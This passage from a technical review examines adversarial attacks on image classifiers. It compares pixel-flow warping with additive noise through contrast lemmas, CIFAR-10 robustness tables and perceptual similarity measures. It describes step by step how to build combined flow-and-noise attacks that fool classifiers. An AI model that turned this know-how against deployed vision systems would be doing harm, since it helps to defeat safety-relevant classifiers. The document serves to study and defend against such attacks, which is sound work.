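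Take the patch used earlier, with the output pixel at A, its neighbours B to the right and C below, and D diagonally opposite. The reading position lies *a* to the right and *b* down. Since the four interpolation weights add up to 1, subtracting A from the interpolated value leaves only differences from A:

$$x' - A = a(1-b)(B-A) + (1-a)b\,(C-A) + ab\,(D-A)$$

This is Lemma 1. For moves to the left or upwards, the same formula holds with the neighbours on that side.

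Now let K₈ be the largest difference between the pixel and any of its eight neighbours. No difference on the right-hand side is larger than K₈, and the three weights add up to *a* + *b* − *ab*. Both *a* and *b* are at most ε, so

$$|x' - A| \;\le\; (a+b-ab)\,K_8 \;\le\; (2\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2)\,K_8 \;\le\; 2\varepsilon K_8$$

Jordan and colleagues use the last and loosest of these bounds to derive Lemma 2. Under this lemma, if K₈ is below δ/(2ε), no allowed flow can change the pixel by as much as δ, but an additive attacker can change it more.

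For the opposite case, let K₄ be the largest difference between the pixel and the four neighbours that share a side with it. The attacker can move the reading position by the full ε straight towards the most different neighbour. Then one of *a* and *b* is ε and the other is zero, so the pixel changes by exactly εK₄. This proves Lemma 3, which states that a flow can change the pixel by more than δ if K₄ is above δ/ε.

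Suppose δ = 8 and ε = 0.5. At a straight edge between black (0) and white (255), a flow can change a pixel by 0.5 × 255 = 127.5, about sixteen times the additive attacker's maximum of 8. In a patch of clear sky where neighbouring values differ by at most 2, the sharper bound limits the change to (1 − 0.25) × 2 = 1.5, less than a fifth of the additive attacker's maximum.

The sharper factor, 2ε − ε², is the best possible, because an isolated dot attains it. If a white pixel is surrounded by black and the attacker moves its reading position half a pixel both sideways and down, three of the four pixels in the average are black, so the value falls by 191, from 255 to about 64. A flow attacker can therefore change pixel values more at isolated dots and the sharp corners of objects than at straight edges of the same contrast.

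The choice of factor affects how many pixels count as low-contrast. For δ = 8 the thresholds are:

| ε (pixels) | Flow is weaker if K₈ is below (factor 2ε) | Flow is weaker if K₈ is below (factor 2ε − ε²) | Flow can be stronger if K₄ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 15.7 | 26.7 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 10.7 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Pixels between the thresholds satisfy neither condition, and which attack can change them more depends on how their neighbours are arranged. With the sharper factor, the gap between the thresholds shrinks as ε grows and almost disappears at ε = 1, because the attacker can then copy a neighbour.

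Zero padding creates an edge at the image border, even where the image is flat. If a border pixel in a uniform wall has value 200, its neighbour outside the image has value 0, so moving its sampling position half a pixel outwards halves its brightness. Alaifari et al. and Ruoss et al. avoid this by allowing only flows that sample from inside the image.

### Images that need both noise and flow

Jordan and colleagues combine the lemmas into a theorem about an attacker who may use both methods. Suppose an image contains a low-contrast pixel *p* with K₈ below δ/(2ε), and a high-contrast pixel *q* with K₄ of at least δ/ε. If the attacker adds δ to *p* and applies a flow at *q*, neither noise nor flow alone could have produced the resulting image, because flow cannot change *p* by as much as δ and noise cannot change *q* by more than δ. In the example above, *p* could be a pixel in the sky, raised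 by 8, and *q* a pixel on the black-and-white edge, raised by 127.5.

The words "at least" in the theorem are a small error, because the inequality should be strict, as it is in Lemma 3. If K₄ is exactly δ/ε, moving straight towards the most different neighbour changes *q* by exactly δ, and noise can do the same. With δ = 8 and ε = 0.5 again, suppose one neighbour of *q* differs from it by 16 and all the others equal it. No allowed flow then changes *q* by more than 8, and noise alone can produce the image in the proof.

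The error is easy to repair because the attacker can also add noise at *q*. If the flow changes *q* by 8 and noise adds another 8, the total change is 16, which noise alone cannot reach. The argument doesn't need a high-contrast pixel. If the neighbour differs by only 2, the flow changes *q* by 1 and the noise brings the total to 9. Together, the two methods can produce new images whenever the picture has one low-contrast pixel and isn't a single uniform colour.

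That makes the theorem true of practically every photograph, but also less informative. By the same reasoning, noise of up to 8 followed by noise of up to 1 reaches images that neither could reach alone, and nobody would call those two attacks complementary. The lemmas are more useful because they show that each method can change a pixel more than the other can in some places. But they cover only which images an attacker can produce. The next section covers the experimental question of whether any of the additional images fool a classifier.

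In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) adopted Jordan and colleagues' definition of a threat model and proved a similar theorem for noise combined with a brightness change that multiplies every pixel by the same factor. The theorem requires that the brightness change can exceed the noise limit on at least one pixel. For example, if the noise limit is 8 and the brightness may change by up to 10%, the image needs at least one pixel above 80. Like Jordan and colleagues' theorem, it is limited because it compares sets of images rather than success rates.

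The restriction to ε ≤ 1 is more serious, because the experiments of Jordan and colleagues use 1.6. Neither Lemma 2 nor Lemma 3 holds at that size:

- With δ = 8 and ε = 1.6, Lemma 2 would call a pixel low-contrast if its eight neighbours are within 2.5 of it. But the attacker can now read past those neighbours. If a pixel two places away differs by 200, a move of 1.6 pixels towards it changes the value by about 120.
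- Lemma 3 would promise a change of more than 8 wherever a neighbour differs by more than 5. If the neighbour differs by 6 and nothing else within reach differs by more, no flow can change the pixel by more than 6.

When ε = 1.6, a flow changes a pixel by less than 8 if every pixel within two places of it, diagonals included, differs from it by less than 8. A flow can change the pixel by more than 8 if any of its eight nearest neighbours differs from it by more than 8, because the attacker can copy that neighbour. The theorem holds with these corrected conditions, but the low-contrast region must be 5×5 pixels instead of 3×3.

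The lemmas also depend on bilinear interpolation. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which targets classifiers of radar images, warps an image by moving a set of control points and then resamples it with bicubic interpolation. Bicubic interpolation draws on sixteen pixels and gives some of them negative weight. In PyTorch's version, a reading position halfway between two pixels gives each a weight of about 0.59 along that axis, and the next pixel on either side about −0.09. If a pixel and its eight neighbours all have the value 30 and the column two places to the right has the value 230, moving the reading position half a pixel to the right lowers the pixel's value by almost 19. Under bilinear interpolation, the same move would change nothing, because K₈ is zero.

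To check that real images meet the theorem's conditions, Jordan and colleagues drew 384 random images from CIFAR-10 and counted the pixels that satisfied each condition. Every image contained at least one high-contrast and one low-contrast pixel, so exceptions probably make up less than 1% of CIFAR-10. In each image, a large share of the pixels satisfied one condition or the other. These shares depend heavily on δ and ε, but Jordan and colleagues don't give the values they used for the count. If they used the limits from their experiments, 8 and 1.6, the thresholds would be 2.5 and 5, where the lemmas no longer apply. The general conclusion is probably still safe, because photographs nearly always contain some edge and some even surface.

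### Contrast as a noise budget

The lemmas describe one pixel at a time. To estimate what a flow can do to the classifier, the attacker has to add up the effects of all the pixels, and for small flows this is straightforward. Let g_{i,c} be the gradient of the loss with respect to colour channel *c* of pixel *i*, and let ∇x_{i,c} be the horizontal and vertical slopes of that channel there. The chain rule from the first section then gives the effect of a small flow:

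$$L(x') - L(x) \approx \sum_i h_i \cdot f_i, \qquad h_i = \sum_c g_{i,c}\,\nabla x_{i,c}$$

ADef looks for the flow with the smallest sum of squares, but an attacker under the square limit can set each component of each flow vector separately. The best choice is +ε where the matching component of h_i is positive and −ε where it is negative. Every pixel that matters then moves to a corner of its square, and the loss rises by about

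$$\varepsilon \sum_i \|h_i\|_1$$

where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the two components. Under a disc limit, the best flow vector points along h_i, and the ℓ1 norm becomes the ordinary length.

The corresponding estimate for an additive attack is δ times the sum of |g_{i,c}| over all pixels and channels. On a greyscale image the two formulas are nearly the same. The flow attack behaves like additive noise with a separate budget for each pixel:

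$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\left(\left|\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial u}\right| + \left|\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial v}\right|\right)$$

An additive attacker has the same 8 everywhere, while a flow attacker has a large budget along edges and almost none on even surfaces.

In the patch from the first section, the pixel of value 40 has a neighbour of 200 to its right and one of 60 below, so its slopes are 160 and 20 and its budget is 180ε. A flow limit of 0.05 pixels therefore gives a budget of 9, which is more than the usual noise limit. This estimate is good, since the exact change at that corner of the square is 8.75. The estimate is worse at ε = 0.5, where the formula gives 90 but the largest increase available within the patch is 80. The diagonal pixel is darker than it would be if the slopes were constant, so moving down as well as right gives a smaller increase than moving right alone. At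 1.6 pixels the estimate means little, because the reading position can leave the patch.

The comparison with noise is also imperfect for small flows, since an additive attacker can brighten or darken any pixel and a flow attacker often can't. Because of the kink at zero flow, a pixel that is darker than all its neighbours can only become brighter. The formula doesn't capture this because it uses a single slope per axis. If the classifier is vulnerable only to darkening that pixel, the pixel's high contrast doesn't help the attacker.

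Colour further limits the flow attacker. Suppose all three channels rise by 100 per pixel across an edge, and the loss would increase if the pixel became redder or less green, with equal sensitivity to both. An additive attacker can raise red and lower green, increasing the loss each way, but a flow attacker must change both by the same amount, so the effects cancel and h_i is zero. The formula must therefore sum over channels before taking absolute values, because adding up a separate budget for each channel would overstate what a flow can do.

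h_i has two factors, contrast and the classifier's sensitivity. A flow can change the pixels of a striped shirt by 200 without affecting the loss if the classifier's output doesn't depend on the shirt. A sixteenfold advantage in pixel change therefore does not imply that flow attacks are sixteen times as strong.

Trained classifiers seem to be much less sensitive to ordinary deformations than to noise. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) applied random smooth deformations that moved pixels near the centre of the image by about one pixel on average. They compared the resulting change in a network's output with the change caused by random noise that altered the image by the same Euclidean distance. In untrained networks the two effects were about equal. After training, modern architectures had a squared change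 in output 10 to 100 times smaller for deformations than for noise (about 3 to 10 times smaller without the square) on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Simple fully connected networks showed no such improvement.

More stable networks were also more accurate. Across fifteen architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly 0.2 times the square root of the ratio between the two squared effects, so a network with a ratio of 0.04 would misclassify about 4% of images. Training on shifted and cropped images made little difference to these results, which suggests that networks learn most of the stability from the photographs themselves.

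Classifiers may still be vulnerable to flow attacks despite this evidence, because Petrini and colleagues studied typical deformations, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. With a random flow, the terms h_i · f_i have mixed signs and largely cancel, but an attacker chooses the sign of every term. The random deformations were also smooth, while the square limit allows ragged flows that a network has no reason to have learned to ignore. The results do rule out using the size of the pixel change to measure how dangerous a flow is.

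If contrast and sensitivity both matter, noise and flow should not always succeed on the same images. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, among their ImageNet photographs, those vulnerable to noise under a Euclidean limit only partly overlapped with those vulnerable to stAdv. This is better evidence that the two attacks complement each other than the theorem is, because it concerns images that fooled a classifier.

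## Bounded flow and additive noise tested on CIFAR-10

An attacker who combines noise and flow can produce images that neither method produces alone, but this matters only if classifiers misclassify some of them. Jordan and colleagues tested whether they do on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-32, a small network that classifies about 92% of unaltered images correctly. They also attacked an ImageNet classifier, but they mostly report CIFAR-10 results because they found that even the most basic attacks broke ImageNet classifiers.

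### Running the combined attack

The attacker has white-box access and wants any wrong label. The noise limit δ is 8 and the flow limit ε is 1.6 pixels. For each image the attack adjusts 3,072 noise values and 2,048 reading coordinates together, and each iteration goes as follows:

1. Add the current noise to the image.
2. Resample the noisy image at the current reading positions.
3. Classify the result, and compute the margin loss plus 0.05 times stAdv's smoothness penalty.
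4. Compute the gradient of that sum for every noise value and coordinate, and update them all with Adam, a standard optimizer.
5. Clip each noise value to between −8 and 8, and each coordinate to within 1.6 pixels of the pixel's own position.

The attack runs until the loss converges, for at least 100 iterations. A pure flow attack leaves out the noise, and a pure noise attack leaves out the resampling and the penalty.

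Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by a running average of the gradient's size, so every parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, however small its gradient. Jordan and colleagues set the learning rate to 0.01. If their coordinates ran from −1 to 1 across the image, each step moved a sampling coordinate by about 0.16 pixels, and the coordinate could reach its limit in ten steps.

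They report that the order of noise and flow makes little difference. In principle, applying the flow first gives the attacker slightly more freedom. Bilinear resampling is linear, so resampling a noisy image gives the resampled image plus the resampled noise. The resampled noise stays between −8 and 8 because it is an average of values in that range. The attacker can therefore make any noise-first image by applying the flow first instead. The reverse is not true, because if the noise comes first, two output pixels sampled from the same place must have the same noise.

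### Which training protects against which attack

Jordan and colleagues trained five more versions of the network on different attacks, then attacked all six. The whole-image attack in the table rotates the image by up to 7.5° and shifts it by up to 3.2 pixels. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Trained on | Unaltered | Rotation and shift | Noise | Flow | Noise and flow |
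|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 92.4 | 56.02 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| Single-step noise (FGSM) | 90.07 | 62.11 | 0.49 | 2.56 | 0.05 |
| Noise | 81.28 | 58.91 | 38.14 | 14.02 | 5.42 |
| Noise, rotation and shift | 83.53 | 70.27 | 34.29 | 16.05 | 4.97 |
| Flow | 83.62 | 71.41 | 0.36 | 23.90 | 0.07 |
| Noise and flow | 82.07 | 63.98 | 36.71 | 24.30 | 9.74 |

They conclude that the attacks are "orthogonal", meaning that training against one doesn't protect against the other. This fits the flow-trained classifier well, since its accuracy under noise is 0.36%, but it fits the noise-trained classifier less well. Under flow, the noise-trained classifier has 14.02% accuracy, compared with 1.75% for the undefended network and 23.90% for the flow-trained classifier. Noise training therefore gives more than half the protection against flow that flow training does.

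The analysis of local contrast suggests a reason for the asymmetry. A classifier trained on noise has to become less sensitive to pixel values everywhere, including along edges, where flow attacks have the most effect. A classifier trained on flow can stay very sensitive in flat regions, because flow barely changes those regions in its training images. Later work, covered in the next section, finds more overlap between the two kinds of robustness.

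Jordan and colleagues also state that the best defence against each attack is training on that attack alone. In their table, however, joint training did slightly better against flow (24.30% to 23.90%), though a gap that small is effectively a tie. Under noise, joint training did only 1.4 points worse. It seems reasonable for a defender who expects one attack or the other, but inadequate for one who expects both at once, because 9.74% is still very low.

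Training on flow also made the classifier more robust to rotations and shifts, though its attacked training images included neither. Its accuracy under these attacks was 71.41%, slightly higher than that of the classifier trained on noise, rotation and shift together, even though many of the rotations and shifts exceed the 1.6-pixel limit.

The FGSM row shows that a weak attack can overstate a classifier's robustness. This classifier scored 95.01% under the single-step attack it was trained on, which is higher than its accuracy on unaltered images, so that attack was plainly not finding the worst images. PGD with the same noise limit reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.49%.

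A rough calculation suggests that noise and flow together fool the classifier on some images where each fails alone, though the table doesn't show this directly. Suppose an attacker tries noise and flow separately on the jointly trained classifier and needs only one to work. If the two attacks succeeded independently, about 10.9% of images would resist both (0.3671 × 0.2430 / 0.8207). The true figure should be higher, because images that resist one attack are probably more likely to resist the other. The combined attack left only 9.74% correctly classified. Jordan and colleagues don't report how many images resisted each attack alone but not the combination, a count that would settle the question.

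### How strong were the attacks?

Every accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since a better search could find more errors. The results show small signs of this. An attacker who may add noise, rotate and shift can choose only to add noise, so the combined attack should never do worse than noise alone. Yet the FGSM-trained classifier kept 0.69% accuracy under the combined attack and 0.49% under noise alone. Jordan and colleagues do not report using random restarts, which matter more for flow than for noise because of the kinks where reading positions cross whole-pixel lines.

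The smoothness penalty is a bigger concern. The threat model allows any flow within 1.6 pixels, but the attack's objective penalizes uneven flows. In a checkerboard flow, for example, alternate pixels move 1.6 pixels left and right. If the penalty is the sum that Xiao and colleagues defined, its weighted value for this flow is about 635 with coordinates in pixels and about 40 with coordinates from −1 to 1. The margin loss is probably well below 40 for most images, so the attack would rarely produce such a flow even if it fooled the classifier. The 14.02% and 23.90% therefore measure robustness to fairly smooth flows, and accuracy against every flow within the limit could be much lower.

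Laidlaw and Feizi ran nearly the same experiment with the same toolbox and architecture, but with a learning rate of 0.001. They trained their own classifiers and attacked them with 100 and then 300 iterations:

| Trained on | Attacked with | Jordan and colleagues | Laidlaw and Feizi, 100 iterations | Laidlaw and Feizi, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Noise | 38.14% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
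| Noise | Flow | 14.02% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| Flow | Noise | 0.36% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Flow | Flow | 23.90% | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Both | Both | 9.74% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

The pattern holds, although individual figures differ by several points. A hundred iterations were clearly too few in the rerun, especially for flow. This doesn't prove that the original attacks stopped too early, because their learning rate was ten times higher. At a learning rate of 0.001, a coordinate moves by only about 0.1 in a hundred steps, which equals the full flow limit if Laidlaw and Feizi kept the original limit.

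The paper also reports attacks on a classifier trained with TRADES, a method designed for additive noise. This classifier kept 26.6% accuracy under flow, slightly more than the classifier trained on flow, and 8.6% under noise and flow together. This is further evidence against a clean separation between the two kinds of robustness. But elsewhere the paper describes its TRADES model as a WideResNet, a larger kind of network, so size may explain part of the result.

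Adding a third attack, which recolours the image, cut accuracy further, from 7.6% to 4.1% for the classifier trained on noise and flow. A classifier trained on all three attacks scored only 3.6% against all three and 3.5% against flow alone, where noise training achieved 16.0%. Laidlaw and Feizi point out that combined attacks have more parameters to optimize and need many iterations, so producing strong ones during training takes a lot of computation. That may be why training on all three worked so badly as a defence.

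It is harder to say how much these results depend on using one small architecture. Laidlaw and colleagues later trained ResNet-50s, with 23.5 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Under stAdv, their flow-trained classifier kept 53.9% accuracy, more than twice the ResNet-32 figure, while their noise-trained classifier kept only 4.8%. Network size is only one possible explanation, since the attack settings may also differ. But the dataset alone clearly doesn't determine the size of the gap between the two kinds of training.

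### LPIPS and SSIM

Loosening the threat model can't weaken the best possible attack, so the low accuracy under noise and flow together is partly a matter of definition. Jordan and colleagues therefore asked whether the stronger attack also changes the images more visibly. They used two automatic measures to assess this, rather than showing the images to people.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows. *AFLOW* (2023), which uses it to assess another attack, describes it as covering luminance, contrast and structure. For one window it is

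$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

where μ and μ′ are the mean values of the two windows, σ² and σ′² their variances, σ_xx′ their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over windows. Identical images score 1, so 1 − SSIM serves as a distance.

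SSIM compares each window with the one at the same position in the other image, which makes it awkward for judging flows. In the earlier example of black and white stripes one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift barely changes a window's mean and variance but reverses the sign of the covariance. SSIM therefore falls from 1 to nearly −1, its minimum, even though the stripes look the same to a viewer.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares images inside a neural network trained to classify photographs. Both images go through the network, and at each position in several layers the channel activations are scaled to a vector of length 1. In its simplest form, the distance is

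$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_p \big\| \hat g_{l,p}(x) - \hat g_{l,p}(x') \big\|^2$$

where ĝ_{l,p} is the scaled vector at position *p* of layer *l*, and N_l is the number of positions in that layer. The original version also weights the channels to match human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the weights and take the square root of the sum, so their distances are not on the same scale as those of Jordan and colleagues.

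### Stronger attacks at a smaller measured distance

Jordan and colleagues varied the two limits and attacked the jointly trained classifier each time, because the undefended one failed too easily to show any differences. They multiplied LPIPS by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100 for readability:

| Noise limit δ | Flow limit ε (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.09% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
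| 4 | 0.8 | 28.20% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.30% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.81% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 22.03% | 3.45 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.74% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

The main finding is that adding a little flow to a noise attack makes it stronger and reduces both distances. Allowing 0.4 pixels of flow on top of noise of 8 lowers accuracy from 36.09% to 22.81%. Halving both limits gives an attack that is stronger than full noise and only slightly weaker than full flow.

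An attacker with more freedom changes the image less, probably because further changes don't improve the margin loss once the classifier is wrong. An attacker who can use both flow and additive noise reaches that point sooner and needs less of each.

This also makes the comparison between 2.83 and 2.63 less clear. A failing attack keeps perturbing the image until it has used most of its budget. Jordan and colleagues don't specify whether the averages include failed attacks. If they do, an attack that fails less often will have a lower average distance for that reason alone. It is safer to compare attacks of similar strength. Among the three combinations that leave between 22% and 25% accuracy, flow alone has an LPIPS of 5.00, flow with a little noise 3.45, and noise with a little flow 2.63. The paper's heatmaps show the same pattern over a finer range of limits, where a mixture always has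 the smallest LPIPS at a given accuracy.

A further experiment removed both limits and let the attacker minimize LPIPS directly while fooling the noise-trained classifier. Noise alone and noise with flow both succeeded on every image, but adding flow reduced the LPIPS distance by about a third, from 0.231 to 0.158. An attacker who optimizes a measure may simply be exploiting its flaws. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) showed that changing a single pixel could reverse which of two images was closer to a reference according to one version of LPIPS, in 82% of cases. However, 1 − SSIM, which the attacker wasn't optimizing, also fell by about a third in this experiment.

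### What people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 human judgements of attacked ImageNet photographs, including those behind the stAdv results described earlier. They tested noise in the same way, and participants reported a difference in 7% of pairs with noise of 2, 11% with 4 and 39% with 8. With the largest flow bound, they reported a difference in 37%, so flow at that setting was about as visible to them as noise of 8. At these two settings, each attack also succeeded on roughly 55% of images against a classifier trained to resist it.

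On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the full flow attack's LPIPS distance was nearly twice that of the full noise attack. The images and classifiers differ too much for the results to contradict each other, and the same study gives some reason to trust LPIPS. With activations from AlexNet, an early image classifier, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different, across all the attacks and bounds. A measure that ranks attacks this well is probably good enough to separate 2.63 from 5.00, but it is much less certain that it can separate 2.63 from 2.83. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't show people any images that combined noise and flow, so their study doesn't test the main finding directly.

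Other studies suggest that both measures penalise displacement too heavily. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, took pairs of distorted images, shifted both by one pixel, and checked whether each measure still rated the same one closer to the original. On images 64 pixels wide, SSIM reversed its ranking in 13% of cases and LPIPS in 7%. On images 256 pixels wide, both did so in about 3%. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so the problem may be worse there. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) found that a two-pixel shift lowered the score of a multi-scale version of SSIM by about 18 points on a benchmark of human judgements, and that of LPIPS by 3 or 7 points depending on the version. If the measures exaggerate how visible flow is, adding 0.4 pixels of it to a noise attack may be even more worthwhile than the table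 suggests.

Ghildyal and Liu also showed 30 people two 256-pixel-wide patches side by side and asked whether the patches were the same. They had told participants that one might be shifted.

| Shift (pixels) | Answered "same" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% |
| 3 | 34.7% |
| 5 | 26.7% |
| 9 | 10.0% |

This makes a limit of 1.6 pixels look generous on CIFAR-10. It is equivalent to almost 13 pixels on a patch 256 pixels wide, and most people would notice a uniform shift of that size if they were looking for it. The assumption that every image within the limit looks unchanged is therefore hard to defend, even though an adversarial flow needn't reach the limit everywhere and viewers who aren't expecting a shift will miss more.

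*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) compared six image quality measures, including SSIM, with the smallest shifts, rotations, and changes of scale and lighting that people could detect. None matched human thresholds for all four kinds of change.

Whole-image movements are a limited guide to flows that vary from pixel to pixel. *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff* (Mahncke, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues, 2025) provides closer evidence. The researchers displaced pixels with random fields and varied both the strength of the displacement and how quickly it changed across the image. Participants saw three images in turn, away from the centre of their gaze, and picked the odd one out. They needed stronger displacements to spot the difference when the field varied slowly or when the image was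 mostly texture rather than a scene with clear objects.

These fields were random rather than adversarial, and people see less detail away from the centre of their gaze, so the thresholds don't carry over to flow attacks. The pattern still supports keeping some control on smoothness as well as a displacement limit, because the same amount of movement can be easy or hard to see depending on how quickly it varies. It also suggests that flows are easier to notice in pictures with clear object boundaries, where attackers have the most contrast to exploit. Mahncke and colleagues found that mean squared pixel error was the same for slowly and quickly varying fields, so it doesn't capture this difference in visibility. They didn't test SSIM or LPIPS.

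Jordan and colleagues argued that human perception should define the threat model. Laidlaw and colleagues put a version of this into practice by limiting LPIPS distance and training classifiers on attacks found within that limit. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier kept 64.5% accuracy under stAdv without training on flow attacks, compared with 53.9% for a classifier trained on stAdv. The advantage seems to come from the strength of the training attacks rather than from LPIPS, since doubling the bound in stAdv training raised accuracy to 76.1%. But the classifier trained with the doubled bound kept only 0.2% accuracy under additive noise, compared with 28.7% for the LPIPS-trained one. The LPIPS-trained classifier's broader protection lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 71.6%, and an attack that searched the whole LPIPS limit still reduced its accuracy to 9.8%.

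## Training classifiers on bounded flow: the 0.3-pixel experiment

Jordan and colleagues' flow-trained classifier got fewer than a quarter of images right under flow and almost none under noise, but their attacker could move reading positions by up to 1.6 pixels. In *Joint Adversarial Training*, Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang of Baidu Research trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against much smaller flows and came to a different view of how robustness to flow relates to robustness to noise.

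They cap the Euclidean length of each flow vector at 1% of the image width, about 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They chose this limit because it seemed a reasonable trade-off between how the images look and how well the attack works, and they report no human study. The positions from which each pixel can be sampled form a disc with about a thirty-sixth of the area of the square that Jordan and colleagues allow.

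### A sign step for vectors

Adversarial training needs a new attack for every batch, which rules out slow solvers like the L-BFGS used for stAdv. Zhang and Wang therefore adapted PGD, replacing the sign in its update with a version that works on whole vectors:

$$\overrightarrow{\mathrm{sign}}(u,v) = \frac{(u,v)}{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}$$

This sets the length of each gradient vector to 1 and keeps its direction. For a gradient of (3, 4), the ordinary sign gives (1, 1), and the vector version gives (0.6, 0.8). The vector version suits a disc, where the best small move points along the gradient. In a flat patch the gradient is zero and the formula divides by zero, so a program has to add a small constant or leave that vector unchanged.

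The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random flow field within the limit.
2. Warp the original image with the current field, and compute the gradient of the loss for each flow vector.
3. Add the vector sign of the gradient, multiplied by the step size.
4. Shorten any vector longer than 0.3 pixels to 0.3, keeping its direction.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Zhang and Wang use the random start to explore the allowed set better. The random start also moves the sampling coordinates off the kink at zero flow.

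In step 2, the attacker must always warp the original image. Warping the previous output again, though simpler to program, would blur the image more with each step, because bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose a row of black pixels contains one pixel of value 200, and the attacker moves every reading position 0.15 pixels to the right and then 0.15 pixels back. If the attacker adds the moves in the flow field, they cancel and the pixel stays at 200. If the attacker warps the image twice, the pixel falls to 149 and each of its neighbours rises to 25.5. After twenty such steps, the classifier would be learning from blurred images. The attacker would also lose track of how far each reading position had moved, and so could not enforce the limit.

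### Two passes for flow and noise

For the joint attack, Zhang and Wang warp the image and then add noise of up to 8. Each step makes two passes through the classifier. The first computes the gradient used to update the flow field. The second warps the original image with the new field, adds the existing noise, and computes the gradient used to update the noise. Jordan and colleagues instead update both from one gradient, so their noise update is based on the previous flow field.

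The second pass adds computation. With *T* attack steps, each training batch needs 2*T* + 1 forward and backward passes, compared with *T* + 1 for noise alone. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version uses five steps and so needs eleven passes, while their single-step version needs three.

The training differs in two other ways. The attack aims for a randomly chosen wrong label, and the classifier learns from smoothed labels, which give most of the weight to the correct class and spread a little over the others. Label smoothing greatly affects how far the results can be trusted.

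### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

The classifiers are wide residual networks, much larger than Jordan and colleagues' ResNet-32. The noise, flow and joint attacks all use 20 steps, random starts and the same limits as in training. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly:

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | Noise | Flow | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 95.6 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
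| Noise, multi-step | 85.7 | 54.9 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 |
| Flow, multi-step | 91.0 | 57.0 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 13.4 |
| Joint, multi-step | 76.4 | 55.8 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 29.6 |
| Noise, one-step | 91.1 | 90.5 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| Flow, one-step | 94.1 | 73.2 | 35.8 | 65.7 | 30.5 |
| Joint, one-step | 92.1 | 88.7 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 53.1 |

A flow of 0.3 pixels is enough to break an undefended classifier completely. Training on flow lowers accuracy on unaltered images less than training on noise does, and joint multi-step training lowers it the most. But under the joint attack, the joint classifier is more than twice as accurate as either of the other two multi-step classifiers.

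The multi-step results also help answer whether noise and flow together fool a classifier on images that resist each attack separately, which Jordan and colleagues left open. The jointly trained classifier gets 50.4% of images right under noise, 60.2% under flow and 76.4% with no attack. If no attack turns a wrong answer into a right one, at least 34.2% of images resisted both separate attacks (50.4 + 60.2 − 76.4). The joint attack left 29.6% correct, so at least 4.6% of images resisted each attack alone but failed under the combination. Longer runs of the separate attacks might have broken some of these images too, but this is more direct evidence than the estimate from Jordan and colleagues' table.

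The one-step classifiers look even better. The joint one keeps 92.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.1% under the joint attack, and it took much less computation to train. Zhang and Wang used this version for the rest of their experiments.

One of those experiments compares ways of combining flow and noise attacks during training. Running the two attacks one after the other, as separate modules, gave a classifier with 31.8% accuracy under the joint attack. Updating both from a single pass gave 23.8%, and the two-pass method gave 53.1%. Zhang and Wang think the single pass handles conflicts between the two attacks badly. However, the single-pass classifier scored 95.5% under FGSM and 91.8% on unaltered images. Higher accuracy under attack than on unaltered images usually means the classifier has learned to defeat one-step attacks in particular, as happened with Jordan and colleagues' FGSM-trained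 network. The gap may therefore be due more to a known failure of one-step training than to conflicts between noise and flow.

### How much of the one-step robustness is real?

Zhang and Wang also trained the one-step joint classifier with smaller limits, then attacked every version with noise of 8, using 20 and then 100 steps. With the flow limit in training fixed at 0.3 pixels, they found:

| Noise limit in training | Accuracy, 20 steps | Accuracy, 100 steps |
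|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.6% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| 6 | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| 8 | 64.0% | 52.7% |

The headline classifier, in the last row, lost more than 11 points of accuracy when the attack ran for longer, so the 20-step attack had not converged. The joint attack had not converged either. It left 53.1% of images correctly classified, slightly more than the 52.7% left by the longer noise attack, even though a joint attacker can always set the flow to zero and use noise alone.

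When Zhang and Wang reversed the order of the two attacks, adding the noise before warping the image, the same classifier's accuracy fell further, to 48.5%. Warping first can produce every image that adding noise first can, so the classifier's accuracy under the original joint threat model is at most 48.5%.

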